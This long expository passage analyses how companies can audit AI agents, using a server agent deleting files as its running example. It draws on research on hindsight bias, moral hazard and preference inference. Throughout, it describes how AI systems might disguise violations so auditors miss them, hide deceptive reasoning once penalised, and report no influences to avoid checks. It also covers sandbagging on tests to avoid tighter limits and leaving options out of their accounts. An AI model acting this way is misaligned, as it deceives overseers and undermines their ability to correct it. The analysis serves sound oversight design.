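An actor facing an audit can also choose a violation that the auditor is less likely to notice. Suppose the server agent gains 15 points by deleting the files openly, or 10 by making the deletion look like routine clean-up. The auditor flags 95% of open violations, 10% of disguised ones and 5% of compliant acts. With an audit rate of 0.2 and a penalty of 100 points, an open violation raises the agent's expected penalty by 18 points compared with complying, and a disguised one raises it by 1 point. The audit therefore deters open deletion but not disguised deletion. The penalty would have to exceed 1,000 points to deter both.

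An auditor's records may overstate the success of enforcement. Suppose that before enforcement there are 100 violations, half of them open and half disguised, and the auditor examines them all. She flags about 52, including 5 of the disguised ones. If penalties stop all the open violations and none of the disguised ones, she flags only 5. Her findings have dropped by 90% while violations have dropped by half, and her miss rate has risen from 48% to 90% although she is no worse at detecting either kind.

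Kovařík and colleagues analyse the extreme case in a model of testing before release. A company runs 1,000 tests on a coding assistant and deploys it for 10,000 tasks only if it never catches the assistant writing insecure code. The tests would almost certainly catch a misaligned assistant that wrote insecure code 1% of the time regardless of the tests. But a strategic assistant that cannot tell tests from real tasks would do best to write insecure code about once in 1,000 tasks. It would then have a 37% chance of passing and, if deployed, would introduce about ten vulnerabilities.

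Kovařík and colleagues then add a third action, *pretend*, which is the most harmful thing the assistant can do that the evaluator cannot distinguish from compliance. A misaligned assistant never complies in this version, because pretending is just as safe and serves its goals better. Their formula implies that if pretending is worth even a thousandth as much to the assistant as open sabotage, its best policy is to pretend every time. It then passes every test, so running more tests makes no difference.

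The model assumes that the evaluator has no chance of noticing the disguised harm. It is not based on an experiment, but Kovařík and colleagues cite cases with a similar pattern. In one, researchers used human judgements of success to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, and the hand learned to look as if it was grasping the object. In another, OpenAI penalised an AI model for deceptive reasoning, and it learned to hide the reasoning while keeping the behaviour. Training on the judgements of people who could be fooled was enough to produce the robot hand's behaviour, presumably without any plan to deceive them.

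The small language models studied by Wang and colleagues are a partial counterexample. Their graders never noticed when an answer followed a user's mistake, yet the models did not follow mistakes more often after training. Behaviour that graders miss seems to become more common only when something else rewards it. For an agent at work, saving time or finishing the task could easily be that reward.

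### Checks that follow the agent's own account

After an incident, an auditor often asks the agent for its reasons and then checks the ones it gives. This can teach an agent to give fewer reasons.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, asked language models how much each part of a question had influenced their answer. The researchers checked a report by replacing that part of the question several times and counting how often the answer changed. The model then lost points according to the square of the difference between the reported and measured influence.

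If auditors choose which factors to check without looking at the model's report, the model scores best by reporting truthfully. This incentive fails when auditors focus most of their checks on the factors the model reports as important. Suppose a message from the billing team would change the server agent's decision 90% of the time, and the agent reports 0.9. With three replacements, the auditor can measure only 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so even this truthful report never matches the measurement exactly, and the agent loses an average of 0.03 points per check. If the agent instead reports that nothing influenced it, nobody checks and it loses nothing.

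Zhang and colleagues calculated which reports would maximise the score of a simulated agent with no other goal. When the checks were proportional to the reported influence, the agent reported zero influence for 36.9% of factors. Adding a bonus for each reported factor that auditors checked created the opposite problem, with the agent claiming influence for factors that had none.

Auditors can remedy this by choosing some of the factors they check without regard to the report. When 10% of the existing checks were chosen this way, the simulated agent reported about 98% of factors truthfully. The result was the same under two other scoring formulas, so it depends mainly on how auditors choose their checks.

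Ten per cent won't be enough in every case. Suppose every factor has the same influence s and auditors make n replacements per check. Telling the truth then beats reporting nothing only if the reserved share is larger than:

(1 − s) / (ns + 1 − s)

With three replacements, this is about 4% for factors that change the answer 90% of the time, but 57% for factors that change it only 20% of the time. Weak influences are easy to conceal because a report of zero influence is nearly right. An auditor who cares about them needs more replacements per check or a larger reserve.

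Zhang and colleagues also tested five commercial language models. Given a table of payoffs, the models overwhelmingly chose to report nothing under proportional checks and to tell the truth when the checks ignored the report. They chose the truthful report much less often when they saw only a description of the rule. Current models therefore seem able to follow this incentive but not very good at working it out. Training on the resulting scores could still teach them to follow it, since training doesn't require them to work it out.

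### When flags outnumber reviewers

AI monitoring makes it easy to flag more acts, but people often still have to review the flags. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a regulator and a firm that can respond to a sanction by redesigning its harmful conduct. The regulator then has to detect the modified violation. For example, if a supplier is penalised because its agent deleted backups, it might release a version that empties the backup files but keeps their names.

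The firm in this model may comply from the start, stop when the regulator first catches it, or keep redesigning indefinitely. Better monitoring can move it from endless redesign to stopping when caught, but only if the regulator's investment reaches a threshold. Below that threshold, the regulator may do more work and detect more violations without reducing the total harm. The threshold rises if the firm can use AI to make its redesigns cheaper.

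Jin and colleagues find that congestion is worst when there are too few people to review what the AI flags. The AI's false alarm rate then matters as much as how intensively it looks for violations.

A low threshold suits a screen only when the company has enough staff to investigate what it flags. The lenient screen in the section on strictness flagged roughly 23,200 deletions, of which only 773 were violations. Suppose the company has enough staff for 2,000 reviews. If they take the flags in random order, they will reach only about 67 of the violations. If the company instead raises the threshold until the screen flags 2,000 deletions in total, about 270 of those will be violations, and the staff can review them all. The stricter screen misses more violations but lets the staff review about four times as many.

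## What a bad outcome says about the decision behind it

A company that penalises its agent for every loss, without investigating what the agent believed, is using the outcome as a test of conduct. Like any other test, this one has a miss rate and a false alarm rate.

### Penalising every loss

Suppose the server agent loses needed data in 2% of its prudent deletions, which follow the company's conduct rule, and in 10% of its reckless ones, which break it. An auditor who flags every loss and nothing else catches 10% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of compliant deletions, so net detection J is 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08.

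If 5% of deletions are reckless, then 10,000 deletions include 500 reckless ones and 9,500 prudent ones. If 10% of the reckless deletions and 2% of the prudent ones cause a loss, then reckless deletions cause 50 losses and prudent ones cause 190. Only 21% of the losses (50 of 240) follow a reckless deletion. Most follow prudent deletions because those are 19 times as common, even though each is only a fifth as likely to cause a loss.

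The other 450 reckless deletions leave no loss for anyone to investigate. The absence of a loss is also very weak evidence of good conduct, because 4.6% of the 9,760 deletions without a loss are reckless, barely less than the 5% among all deletions.

To deter a gain of 20 points, the company needs a penalty of 250 points (20 divided by J, which is 0.08), even if every loss is noticed. A prudent agent then loses an average of 5 points per deletion to bad luck. If half of all losses go unnoticed, J falls to 0.04 and the penalty has to double.

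### Adding evidence about conduct

*Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) makes the economic case for looking beyond the outcome. In its model, an employer cannot see a worker's effort, only the payoff, which depends on both effort and luck. If pay doesn't depend on the payoff, the worker has no reason to make an effort. If pay depends heavily on it, a worker who dislikes risk suffers from bad luck. The best contract compromises by basing bonuses and penalties on how strongly the payoff suggests that the worker made more or less effort than agreed.

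Holmstrom then asks when a further signal can make both sides better off. His answer, now called the *informativeness principle*, is that a signal has value if and only if it reveals something about the worker's action that the payoff does not. Let x be the payoff, y the signal and a the action. The signal is worthless when the probability of each combination of x and y splits into two factors:

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) × h(x, a)

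Only h depends on the action, and h does not contain the signal y. Someone who already knows the payoff therefore learns nothing more about the action from y.

One of Holmstrom's examples is a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine runs. The machine can also stop because of a part he doesn't control. If the employer can find out which part failed, she can pay him more when the failure was outside his control, and both gain.

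For the server agent, x is whether data was lost, and y might be a log entry showing that the agent opened the billing team's message. If that entry is more common among losses that follow reckless deletions than among other losses, the company should use it. The same goes for evidence of what else the agent could have done, such as a record of free disk space. The principle holds however noisy the signal is, as long as it costs nothing to collect and use.

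Holmstrom also points out that a signal remains informative if the employer collects it only after a bad result, which saves money. The table applies this to the server agent. As before, the inquiry misses 30% of violations and flags 5% of compliant acts. Every loss is discovered.

| Audit | Reckless acts flagged | Prudent acts flagged | J | Penalty needed | Prudent agent's expected loss | Share of findings that are correct |
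|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every loss | 10% | 2% | 0.08 | 250 | 5 | 21% |
| Investigate every loss | 7% | 0.1% | 0.069 | 290 | 0.3 | 79% |
| Investigate every act | 70% | 5% | 0.65 | 31 | 1.5 | 42% |

Investigating every loss takes 240 inquiries instead of 10,000. This slightly lowers J because the inquiries clear some reckless agents, so the penalty has to rise, but the prudent agent's expected loss still falls by about 94%.

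Whether the company gains from the inquiry depends on who pays the penalty. Harris and Raviv (1979) find that monitoring brings no gain if the agent is indifferent to risk. A large supplier may be close to that, and could simply pay for every loss its agent causes. (Strict liability works like this, and avoids the question of fault.)

Limits on penalties can also make evidence worthless as a deterrent. *The Value of Performance Signals Under Contracting Constraints* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2017) shows that an informative signal may have no value when the payment cannot change in response. In the server example, 3% of reckless deletions lead to a loss that the inquiry clears, compared with 1.9% of prudent ones. A company whose penalty has reached its upper limit would therefore deter recklessness most by penalising every loss, whatever the inquiry found. Acting on the inquiry's findings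 would spare prudent agents, but it would not improve deterrence.

The principle also doesn't show how much a signal is worth, so it gives a company a reason to want better logs but no way to decide how much to spend on them.

### How knowing the outcome distorts judgement

The table assumes that the inquiry is as accurate after a loss as at other times. Experiments on people suggest that it is less accurate after a loss because of *hindsight bias*, the tendency to think, after learning an outcome, that it was more predictable than it was.

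*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, reprinted from 1975) describes the classic experiments. Students in Israel read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. For some students, the account ended with a sentence that presented one outcome as the true one. In all 24 comparisons, these students gave that outcome a higher probability than students who were told no outcome, by 10.8 percentage points on average. For example, students in one group who were told that the British had won gave a British victory an average probability of 57%, compared with 34% among those told no outcome.

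The reported outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students read that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Those who thought the British had won rated the relevance of this fact at 5.8 out of 7, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1. An auditor who knows that the billing team lost its data could easily give too much weight to an ambiguous message from that team.

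Telling people to ignore the outcome barely helped. When Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they did not know what had happened, the average difference was still 9.2 points. When he asked them to guess the answers of other students who did not know, it was 8.7. This last task closely resembles an auditor's task of judging what an agent could have foreseen.

The replication record for these experiments is mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success, from 2021, and two failures, from 2024 and 2025. The successful replication had 890 participants and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. But there is also evidence for hindsight bias beyond Fischhoff's experiments. *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) cites studies that found it in surgeons, physicians and voters, among others.

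*Outcome bias* is a separate error, which can occur even when the auditor knows the exact probabilities. It means judging a decision more harshly because it turned out badly, despite knowing that the risk was the same either way. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, told 20 students about a physician who chose a heart operation that would relieve a patient's pain and extend his life, but kills 8% of patients. On a scale from −3 to 3, the decision scored 0.85 on average when the patient survived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the cases, scores averaged 0.70 higher after good outcomes than after bad ones.

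Seven of the eight students Baron and Hershey asked agreed that the outcome should not affect their ratings, but those seven also showed the bias. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 online participants and found the same effect.

Participants judging medical cases may suspect that the physician knew more than they did, so Baron and Hershey also used gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, his choice scored 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

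In another experiment, 111 students decided whether to let a classmate keep choosing card gambles on their behalf. After the classmate won, 18 students became more willing and one became less willing. After the classmate lost, five became more willing and 20 became less willing. An operator who withdraws an agent's permission to delete files after one unlucky loss may be making the same mistake of judging a decision by its outcome.

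Good outcomes also mislead auditors. If nobody turns out to need the deleted files, a reckless deletion looks more reasonable than it was. Outcome bias could therefore raise the miss rate in random audits, where most reckless acts have caused no loss.

### The flood experiment

Kamin and Rachlinski tested whether hindsight bias affects judgments of negligence. American courts often treat a failure to take a precaution as negligent if the precaution would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability. The court has to use the probability as it appeared before the accident.

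In the experiment, 76 Stanford undergraduates listened to a half-hour recording, with slides, about a city that had built a drawbridge. Ice or debris caught under the bridge could make the river flood. An operator could prevent this by raising the bridge, but hiring one each winter would cost $100,000. A flood would cause $1 million of damage, so hiring the operator was worthwhile only if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%.

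One group acted as a planning committee that had to decide whether to hire the operator. The other two groups acted as jurors after the city had decided not to hire the operator and a flood had damaged a bakery. Both groups of jurors heard in the recording that they should use only the information available when the city made its decision. In one of these groups, the judge also warned that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked the jurors to think of ways events could have turned out differently.

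| Group | Thought the city should hire, or should have hired, an operator |
|---|---|
| Committee, before any flood | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Jurors, after the flood | 15 of 26 (57.7%) |
| Jurors, after the flood, with the judge's warning | 14 of 25 (56.0%) |

Most jurors condemned a choice that three-quarters of the committee would have made. The gap between the committee and the two groups of jurors is about 33 percentage points (95% interval roughly 11 to 54), so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain.

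The evidence also made this a close case. The river had reached dangerous levels in five of the previous 60 years, about 8%, though it had never risen as high as the new bridge. When the threshold is 10%, a small rise in the estimated probability can reverse the verdict. Hindsight would presumably change fewer verdicts in clearer cases.

Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that a trial may encourage people to assign blame in a way that a planning meeting does not. Their jurors also received no instructions on the burden of proof and did not deliberate together.

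If the city's choice was reasonable, these jurors had a false alarm rate of 58%, compared with 24% for people who did not know about the flood. Suppose hindsight raised the false alarm rate of the server agent's inquiry by the same factor, from 5% to 12%, and left its miss rate unchanged. The share of correct findings when the company investigates every loss would then fall from 79% to 61%.

Hindsight might weaken deterrence only slightly or not at all, because it probably also leads auditors to miss fewer reckless acts. Kamin and Rachlinski expect people who face verdicts skewed by hindsight to take excessive precautions. The server agent, for example, could wake an engineer before every deletion.

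### Reducing the bias

According to Kamin and Rachlinski's review of earlier experiments, hindsight bias persists even when researchers urge people to try harder, pay them for unbiased answers or warn them about it. Asking people to consider other possible outcomes has worked better, though it has never eliminated the bias. In the successful studies, participants had to state reasons why things could have gone differently. In the flood experiment, the judge only asked jurors to think about how things could have gone differently, which may be why the warning failed. An audit form could require the auditor to write down such reasons before she reaches a finding.

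A surer remedy is to hide the outcome from the person judging the conduct. Courts can rarely do this, because jurors know that somebody sued for a reason. A company can do it more easily, by giving an auditor only the part of its agent's log that precedes the deletion.

If every case she reviewed involved a loss, she would still guess the outcome, so the company should mix in deletions that caused no loss. It should also choose the log excerpt by time rather than relevance, because a colleague who knows about the loss and picks out the important entries would pass on the same distortion that Fischhoff found in his students' ratings.

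### Language models as judges

AI models increasingly do this kind of auditing, but no study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have directly tested whether they show hindsight or outcome bias when judging a decision. The benchmark in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) covers 12 other biases, such as favouring longer answers, and most of the models it tests are severely biased. That is a reason not to assume that models are immune to hindsight and outcome bias.

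The closest match to outcome bias is fallacy oversight, one of the judge biases listed in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026). A model with this bias overlooks faulty reasoning because the final answer is correct. But luck can determine whether a backup is lost, and it doesn't determine whether an answer to a logic problem is correct. *BAIT* (2026) includes hindsight bias, but it tests whether models can find passages in news articles that would trigger the bias in a reader.

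A related problem arises when a model's training data includes the outcome of an event. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) explains that this data often contains both the original news and later reports of what followed, so a model's "forecast" may repeat a memorised outcome. An AI auditor trained on news about the PocketOS deletion could similarly have information the agent lacked, even if the log given to the auditor stopped before the deletion.

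A company could cheaply test its own AI auditor for bias by giving it the same records twice, in separate sessions, once with a loss at the end and once without, and comparing how often it flags the agent. To measure bias alone, the records would have to contain everything the agent knew, because otherwise some of the difference could be legitimate.

### Why auditors should not ignore outcomes

An outcome can be evidence about a decision. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, criticises courts for having no systematic way to decide when it is. Baron and Hershey agree that outcomes can matter, but their participants already had all the information available to the decision maker, so they could learn nothing more about the decision from its outcome. Real auditors rarely have that much information. If the log is incomplete, a loss makes it more likely that the agent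 had a warning that is missing from the log.

Baron and Hershey add that outcomes are especially useful when decision makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators about what they knew. This may apply to AI models, since at least one has learned to hide deceptive reasoning when penalized.

Suppose the auditor finds a log entry that is four times as common among reckless deletions as among prudent ones. If 5% of deletions are reckless, the entry alone raises the probability of recklessness to 17%. The loss is five times as likely after a reckless deletion, and if it is independent of the log entry, both together raise the probability to 51%. An auditor who ignored the loss would therefore underestimate the probability of recklessness by a factor of about three.

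The auditor can also count the loss twice. If she examines only cases in which data was lost, 21% of them are reckless, and that figure already reflects the loss. If she then multiplies the odds by five because data was lost, she reaches 57% without any evidence about the agent's conduct. If the record shows everything the agent knew and could have done, the loss should have no further effect on her finding.

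Outcomes are far more informative when an auditor looks at many acts together. Over 100 deletions, a consistently prudent agent would average two losses and a consistently reckless one ten. If the losses are independent, a rule that flags any agent with six or more losses would catch 94% of the reckless agents and wrongly flag under 2% of the prudent ones. J, the difference between those two rates, would be 0.93, compared with 0.08 for a single deletion.

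The rule works much less well for an agent that is only occasionally reckless. If 5% of an agent's deletions are reckless, 1,000 deletions will cause 24 losses on average instead of 20, a difference that chance alone could easily produce.

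## Why an act does not reveal the belief, goal and options behind it

An auditor can tell from the losses across a hundred deletions that an agent destroys needed data too often, but not why. The agent may have misjudged the risk, cared too little about the data, or had no better option. The company's rule treats these cases differently, although the deletions and losses can be identical in all three.

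### Three agents that delete the same files

Assume that the server agent compares two costs. It gives a probability p to somebody needing the files and a weight H to losing files that somebody needs, so it expects deletion to cost pH. Its best alternative costs c. The agent deletes when:

pH < c

If another disk has room, the best alternative is to move the files, which is a small nuisance, so c is 2. If every disk is full, the alternative is to let the service stop, so c is 50.

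| Agent | Belief p | Weight H | Cost of alternative c | pH | Breaks the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful but misinformed | 0.01 | 100 | 2 | 1 | No |
| Indifferent | 0.30 | 1 | 2 | 0.3 | Yes |
| Careful, with no reversible step | 0.30 | 100 | 50 | 30 | No |

All three agents deleted the files. The rule forbids this only if a reversible step is available and the agent has reason to think that somebody needs the data. The misinformed agent had no such reason, assuming that its estimate fitted the information it had, perhaps because somebody had put the wrong retention date on the files. The third agent had no reversible step, so only the indifferent agent broke the rule.

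The auditor can infer from the deletion that pH was below c, but cannot determine three unknowns from one inequality. Equivalently, the agent deletes when p is below c/H, which is 0.02 for the misinformed agent, 2 for the indifferent one and 0.5 for the third. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, the indifferent agent would have deleted the files even if it had been certain that somebody needed them. The third agent would have moved them if it had found a free disk. The auditor cannot infer either fact from what happened that night.

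Observing more outcomes may not help tell the three agents apart. If somebody really needs 30% of such files, all three agents lose needed data in 30% of their deletions, and their loss records would look alike even after a thousand deletions.

The auditor can apply the rule without knowing H, how much the agent cared, if she can establish what the agent believed and whether it had a reversible step available. But auditors often lack direct evidence of either, so they guess one unknown and infer another from it.

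### How a wrong guess becomes a wrong finding

Suppose auditors examine 300 of these deletions, 100 by each kind of agent. The table shows the results if they reason correctly from different starting assumptions.

| What the auditor knows or assumes | Agents she flags | False alarm rate α | Miss rate β | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes the agent cared (H = 100) and could move the files | None | 0% | 100% | 0 |
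| Assumes the agent knew the true risk and could move the files | All three | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Knows the options, assumes the agent knew the true risk | Misinformed and indifferent | 50% | 0% | 0.5 |
| Knows the belief, assumes the agent could move the files | Indifferent and no reversible step | 50% | 0% | 0.5 |
| Knows the belief and the options | Indifferent | 0% | 0% | 1 |

The first auditor thinks a careful agent would have moved the files unless p was below 0.02, so she concludes that every agent thought the risk was tiny. The second starts from a true risk of 30% and concludes that no agent cared. Their findings are opposite, but J is zero for both, so neither auditor deters anything.

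Checking the disks or establishing the agent's beliefs raises J to 0.5. How useful each check is depends on which kinds of innocent agent are common. If most innocent deletions came from misinformed agents, an auditor who checked only the disks would still accuse most of the innocent agents.

### Telling beliefs from goals

In revealed preference analysis, economists try to infer what people want from what they choose. The method is clearest when people know the result of each option. Manski (2004) argues in *Measuring Expectations* that when people are uncertain, many combinations of preferences and expectations fit the same choices.

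One of his examples is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters have taken this as evidence that people value fairness. Manski works out what six kinds of proposer would offer. With $10 to divide, the offers are:

| How the proposer expects the chance of acceptance to change | Wants the most money | Cares equally about both payoffs |
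|---|---|---|
| From 50% to 100% as the offer rises from nothing to half | $2.50 | $5 |
| From 0% to 100% as the offer rises from nothing to half | $5 | $5 |
| From 0% to 100% as the offer rises from nothing to everything | $5 | $6.67 |

Four of the six proposers offer half, and two of those four are selfish. An observer can tell that a proposer who offers $2.50 is selfish only if the observer already knows that no other kinds of proposer exist.

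Another of Manski's examples, about education, is closer to the server agent's case. Some young people may ignore their own ability when they estimate what further schooling would earn them. A researcher who assumes that they consider their ability may wrongly conclude that they don't care about earnings. An auditor who assumes that the agent considered the billing team's message may similarly conclude that the agent was indifferent when it was actually misinformed.

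Economists usually avoid the problem by assuming *rational expectations*, which means people know the true probabilities. Manski finds this implausible in many settings, because people forming expectations have the same trouble learning from limited data as the economists who study them. Consistent choices don't guarantee accurate beliefs either, because the axioms economists cite to justify treating people as maximisers of expected utility don't restrict what those people believe.

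Manski proposes asking people for their probabilities directly. Most people have little to gain by misreporting their chance of losing a job, but an agent questioned after a loss does better if the auditor thinks it had considered the loss unlikely.

Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, asks when decisions and outcomes alone can reveal mistaken beliefs. The main example is judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. When a released defendant fails to appear in court, the judge may have misjudged the risk, may strongly dislike detaining people, or may have learned something at the hearing that the data omit. Outcomes are also missing for detained defendants, since nobody can observe whether they would have come to court.

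The test therefore needs two assumptions. The first is that some facts about a defendant affect the judge's estimate of the risk but not how much she minds each kind of error. The second is that the researcher can put limits on the missing outcomes. Such limits can be estimated in New York City because cases are assigned to judges almost at random.

A judge with accurate beliefs then has to follow a threshold. Among defendants who are alike in every respect that might affect her preferences, no group that she releases should fail to appear in court more often than the highest possible rate for a group that she detains. In the 2022 draft of the article, Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York judges violated this condition between 2008 and 2013. These judges responded too little to the difference between clearly low-risk and clearly high-risk defendants.

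A company could run a similar test on the server agent, although different outcomes would be missing. Staff can still open the files that the agent moved, so the company can count how many were needed. It learns that a deleted file was needed only if someone complains. Suppose staff later open 3% of the log archives that the agent moved and complain about 12% of the database copies that it deleted. At least 12% of the deleted copies were needed, so the agent deleted the kind of file that was more likely to be needed and kept the other. If H and c are the same for both kinds of file, no values of H and c can explain this pattern.

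Both assumptions matter here too. If the law requires the company to keep log archives, H is higher for them and the agent may have been right to keep them. If nobody records complaints, the deleted copies might all have been useless, and the agent might have known that. Rambachan proves the corresponding result for judges, which is that accurate beliefs can explain essentially any pattern of decisions if every characteristic can affect preferences or if the missing outcomes can take any value.

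The test also fails to detect an agent that misjudges every file in the same proportion. Suppose an agent with H at 100 thinks each file is a thirtieth as likely to be needed as it really is. It deletes the same files as an agent with accurate beliefs and H at 3.3. It ranks the files correctly, so it passes the test, and an auditor who assumes its beliefs are accurate would think it barely cares about the data. The misinformed agent, which believed 1% when the truth was 30%, could be of this kind.

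### Agents that plan badly

The inequality pH < c assumes that the agent acts sensibly on its beliefs and goals. A fourth agent might have p at 0.30, H at 100 and c at 2, and delete the files anyway because it lost track of the billing team's message during a long task. It broke the rule, since it had reason to think somebody needed the files and it could have moved them instead. But training it to care more about data would be the wrong remedy.

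*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) studies how an AI system could learn people's goals from their behaviour when people make systematic mistakes. It explains behaviour using a *reward function*, which scores every action in every situation, and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that any reward function fits any behaviour if the observer may choose the planner freely. The proof is to choose a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward function is. The result holds even if the observer knows what the person being observed would do in every possible situation, so watching for longer doesn't help.

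The theorem allows some strange explanations of the server agent's behaviour. The agent may want to destroy data and plan perfectly. It may want to protect data but always choose the worst way of doing so. Or it may have no goal and delete files by reflex.

Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. By this measure, some of the strange explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. Reversing both the goal and the planner also adds almost nothing to the program, so simplicity can't distinguish an agent that wants to protect data from one that wants to destroy it but chooses the actions that serve that goal worst.

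They argue, less formally, that the explanations people find reasonable are more complicated, because these have to specify how strong each bias is. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation of someone's behaviour would have to include such details. (The result about simplicity also depends on the programming language, since a contrived language could make any chosen explanation short.)

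Even so, people often agree about one another's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. An auditor relies on such an assumption when she dismisses the idea that the agent wants to protect data but always plans as badly as possible. If she assumes that it weighs costs sensibly, she can tell the three agents apart by rerunning the decision and changing one fact each time, but no number of reruns can justify that assumption.

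An auditor who makes some assumption about planning can still report a range of possible goals instead of choosing one. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2026) do this for small language models in *The Alignment Auditor*. They trained models to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, so they knew the true goal. They then gave the original and retrained versions of each model the same prompts and tried to recover the goal from the pairs of answers.

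Their method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features of the text. If the retrained model's answer earns D more reward than the original's, the probability that the retrained model prefers its own answer is:

1 / (1 + e^(−αD))

Here α is a fixed constant, not the false alarm rate. If α is 1, a lead of one point gives a probability of 73% and a lead of three points gives 95%. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, this formula is the assumed planner, which usually pursues its goal but makes random errors. The method gives a probability distribution over the weights, so an auditor can see how many goals still fit the answers.

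Bou and colleagues added the data in five rounds, and for a model with about one billion parameters, the range of likely goals narrowed each time. They also used the average estimate from each round to train the original model. With the first-round estimate, the model learned to exploit errors in the inferred goal, avoiding toxic words by drifting off topic, repeating itself and breaking off abruptly. Estimates from later rounds reduced toxicity about as well as the true reward did. A single best estimate after the first round would not have shown how uncertain the goal still was.

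The training test is better evidence than the narrowing of the range, because more data will usually narrow the range in a statistical model of this kind even if the assumed form of the reward is wrong. Bou and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted sum may be too simple for complex behaviour, and that their evidence comes from small to mid-sized models, with a classifier used in place of human judgement. The conference version adds a test on helpfulness.

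The method infers only goals, but a similar range could help in the server case. Suppose the auditor establishes that moving the files would have cost 2 and that p was between 0.05 and 0.30. Since the agent deleted the files, H was below 40 if p was 0.05 and below 6.7 if p was 0.30. She can conclude that the agent gave the data less weight than the 100 a careful agent would give it, but not that it was indifferent.

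### Options that an agent can hide

Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, analyse how to set rewards and permissions for an AI system whose goals and abilities are unknown. Their theoretical model describes the system by the following:

- its feasible actions, such as moving files to another disk
- its payoff from each action in each state of the world, which covers H and the costs in c
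- its belief about the state of the world before it receives any private signal
- its information, meaning how the signals it receives depend on the true state

The server agent's p is its probability that somebody needs the files, and it combines the agent's prior belief with the evidence it has read. For example, an agent might start with a 1% chance that somebody needs the files, then read a message that is about 42 times as likely to exist if somebody needs them as if nobody does. Its p then rises to about 30%.

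Two misinformed agents can reach the same belief in different ways. One never had access to the billing team's inbox. The other read the message but had started out giving only about a 1 in 4,000 chance that anyone needed the files. Both end up putting that chance, p, at 0.01. The company might excuse only the first agent, if "reason to think" refers to what a careful agent would have concluded from the same information.

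In the model, an AI system can hide abilities and information it has, but it cannot fake having them. An agent that can move files can decline to do so, and one that has read the message can act as if it hadn't. But an agent cannot demonstrate that it can move files if it can't, or prove that it knows the message's contents if it never saw them.

Bergemann and colleagues study sandbagging with a model in which AI systems can score below their ability on a test but not above it. A designer tests each system and then sets an upper limit on its actions. If the more able systems have worse goals, the designer would like to give them tighter limits, but they would then score low on purpose to avoid those limits. She can do no better than set one limit for all systems, so the test doesn't help her. If the more able systems have better goals, she can give high scorers looser limits. Less able systems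 cannot fake a high score, so she does as well as if she knew every system's ability and goals.

An audit under the company's rule resembles the first case, because the rule penalises an agent that had a reversible step available and excuses one that had none. Evidence that the agent could do more or knew more can only make the finding worse for it. The indifferent agent could imitate either innocent agent by claiming that it found no free disk or never saw the message, but neither innocent agent would gain by imitating the indifferent one.

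An audit that relies on the AI system's own account will therefore tend to understate the system's options, which leads to misses. If 50 of the 100 indifferent agents in the earlier example hid the free disk and the auditor believed them, β would be 50% even if she made no other errors. This extends the model from permissions and rewards set in advance to findings made after the act.

The agent doesn't need to plan any of this. Bergemann and colleagues point out that if developers retrain or remove systems whose misconduct they detect, the misconduct that escapes detection survives. Accounts that leave out inconvenient options could spread in the same way.

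The asymmetry applies to abilities that an agent has to demonstrate, but claims about abilities are easier to fake. A language model can say it had an option that it never had, as some of the altered models in AuditBench confessed to faults they did not have. The auditor can check such a claim by asking the agent to carry out the action. If the agent fails, she can't be sure whether it was unable or unwilling.

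A list of the agent's permissions can instead overstate its options, because it may include disks that the agent didn't know about. An auditor who treats the list as the option set will then raise false alarms. If she also has the agent's own account, she can sometimes set limits on what the options were, since the agent probably had at least those it admits to and at most those on the list.

### Whether an AI system has beliefs

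The calculations above treat p as if the agent had a definite number in mind, which may not be true of a language model. Bergemann and colleagues discuss the same doubt about preferences. On a literal reading, an AI system's preferences are its rewards, though training makes these complex and hard to observe. On an as-if reading, "preferences" is shorthand for choices consistent enough that an observer can describe the system as if it were maximising something. Bergemann and colleagues don't apply this distinction to beliefs, but it carries over fairly easily.

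On the literal reading, the server agent believes there is a 30% chance that somebody needs the files if something inside the model represents that chance and influences whether it deletes them. The misinformed agent and the indifferent one then differ internally even when they behave alike, and a researcher could look for that difference. But the model may have issued the command because similar situations in training usually ended that way, without representing any chance that somebody needed the files. In that case, the question of what it believed has no answer.

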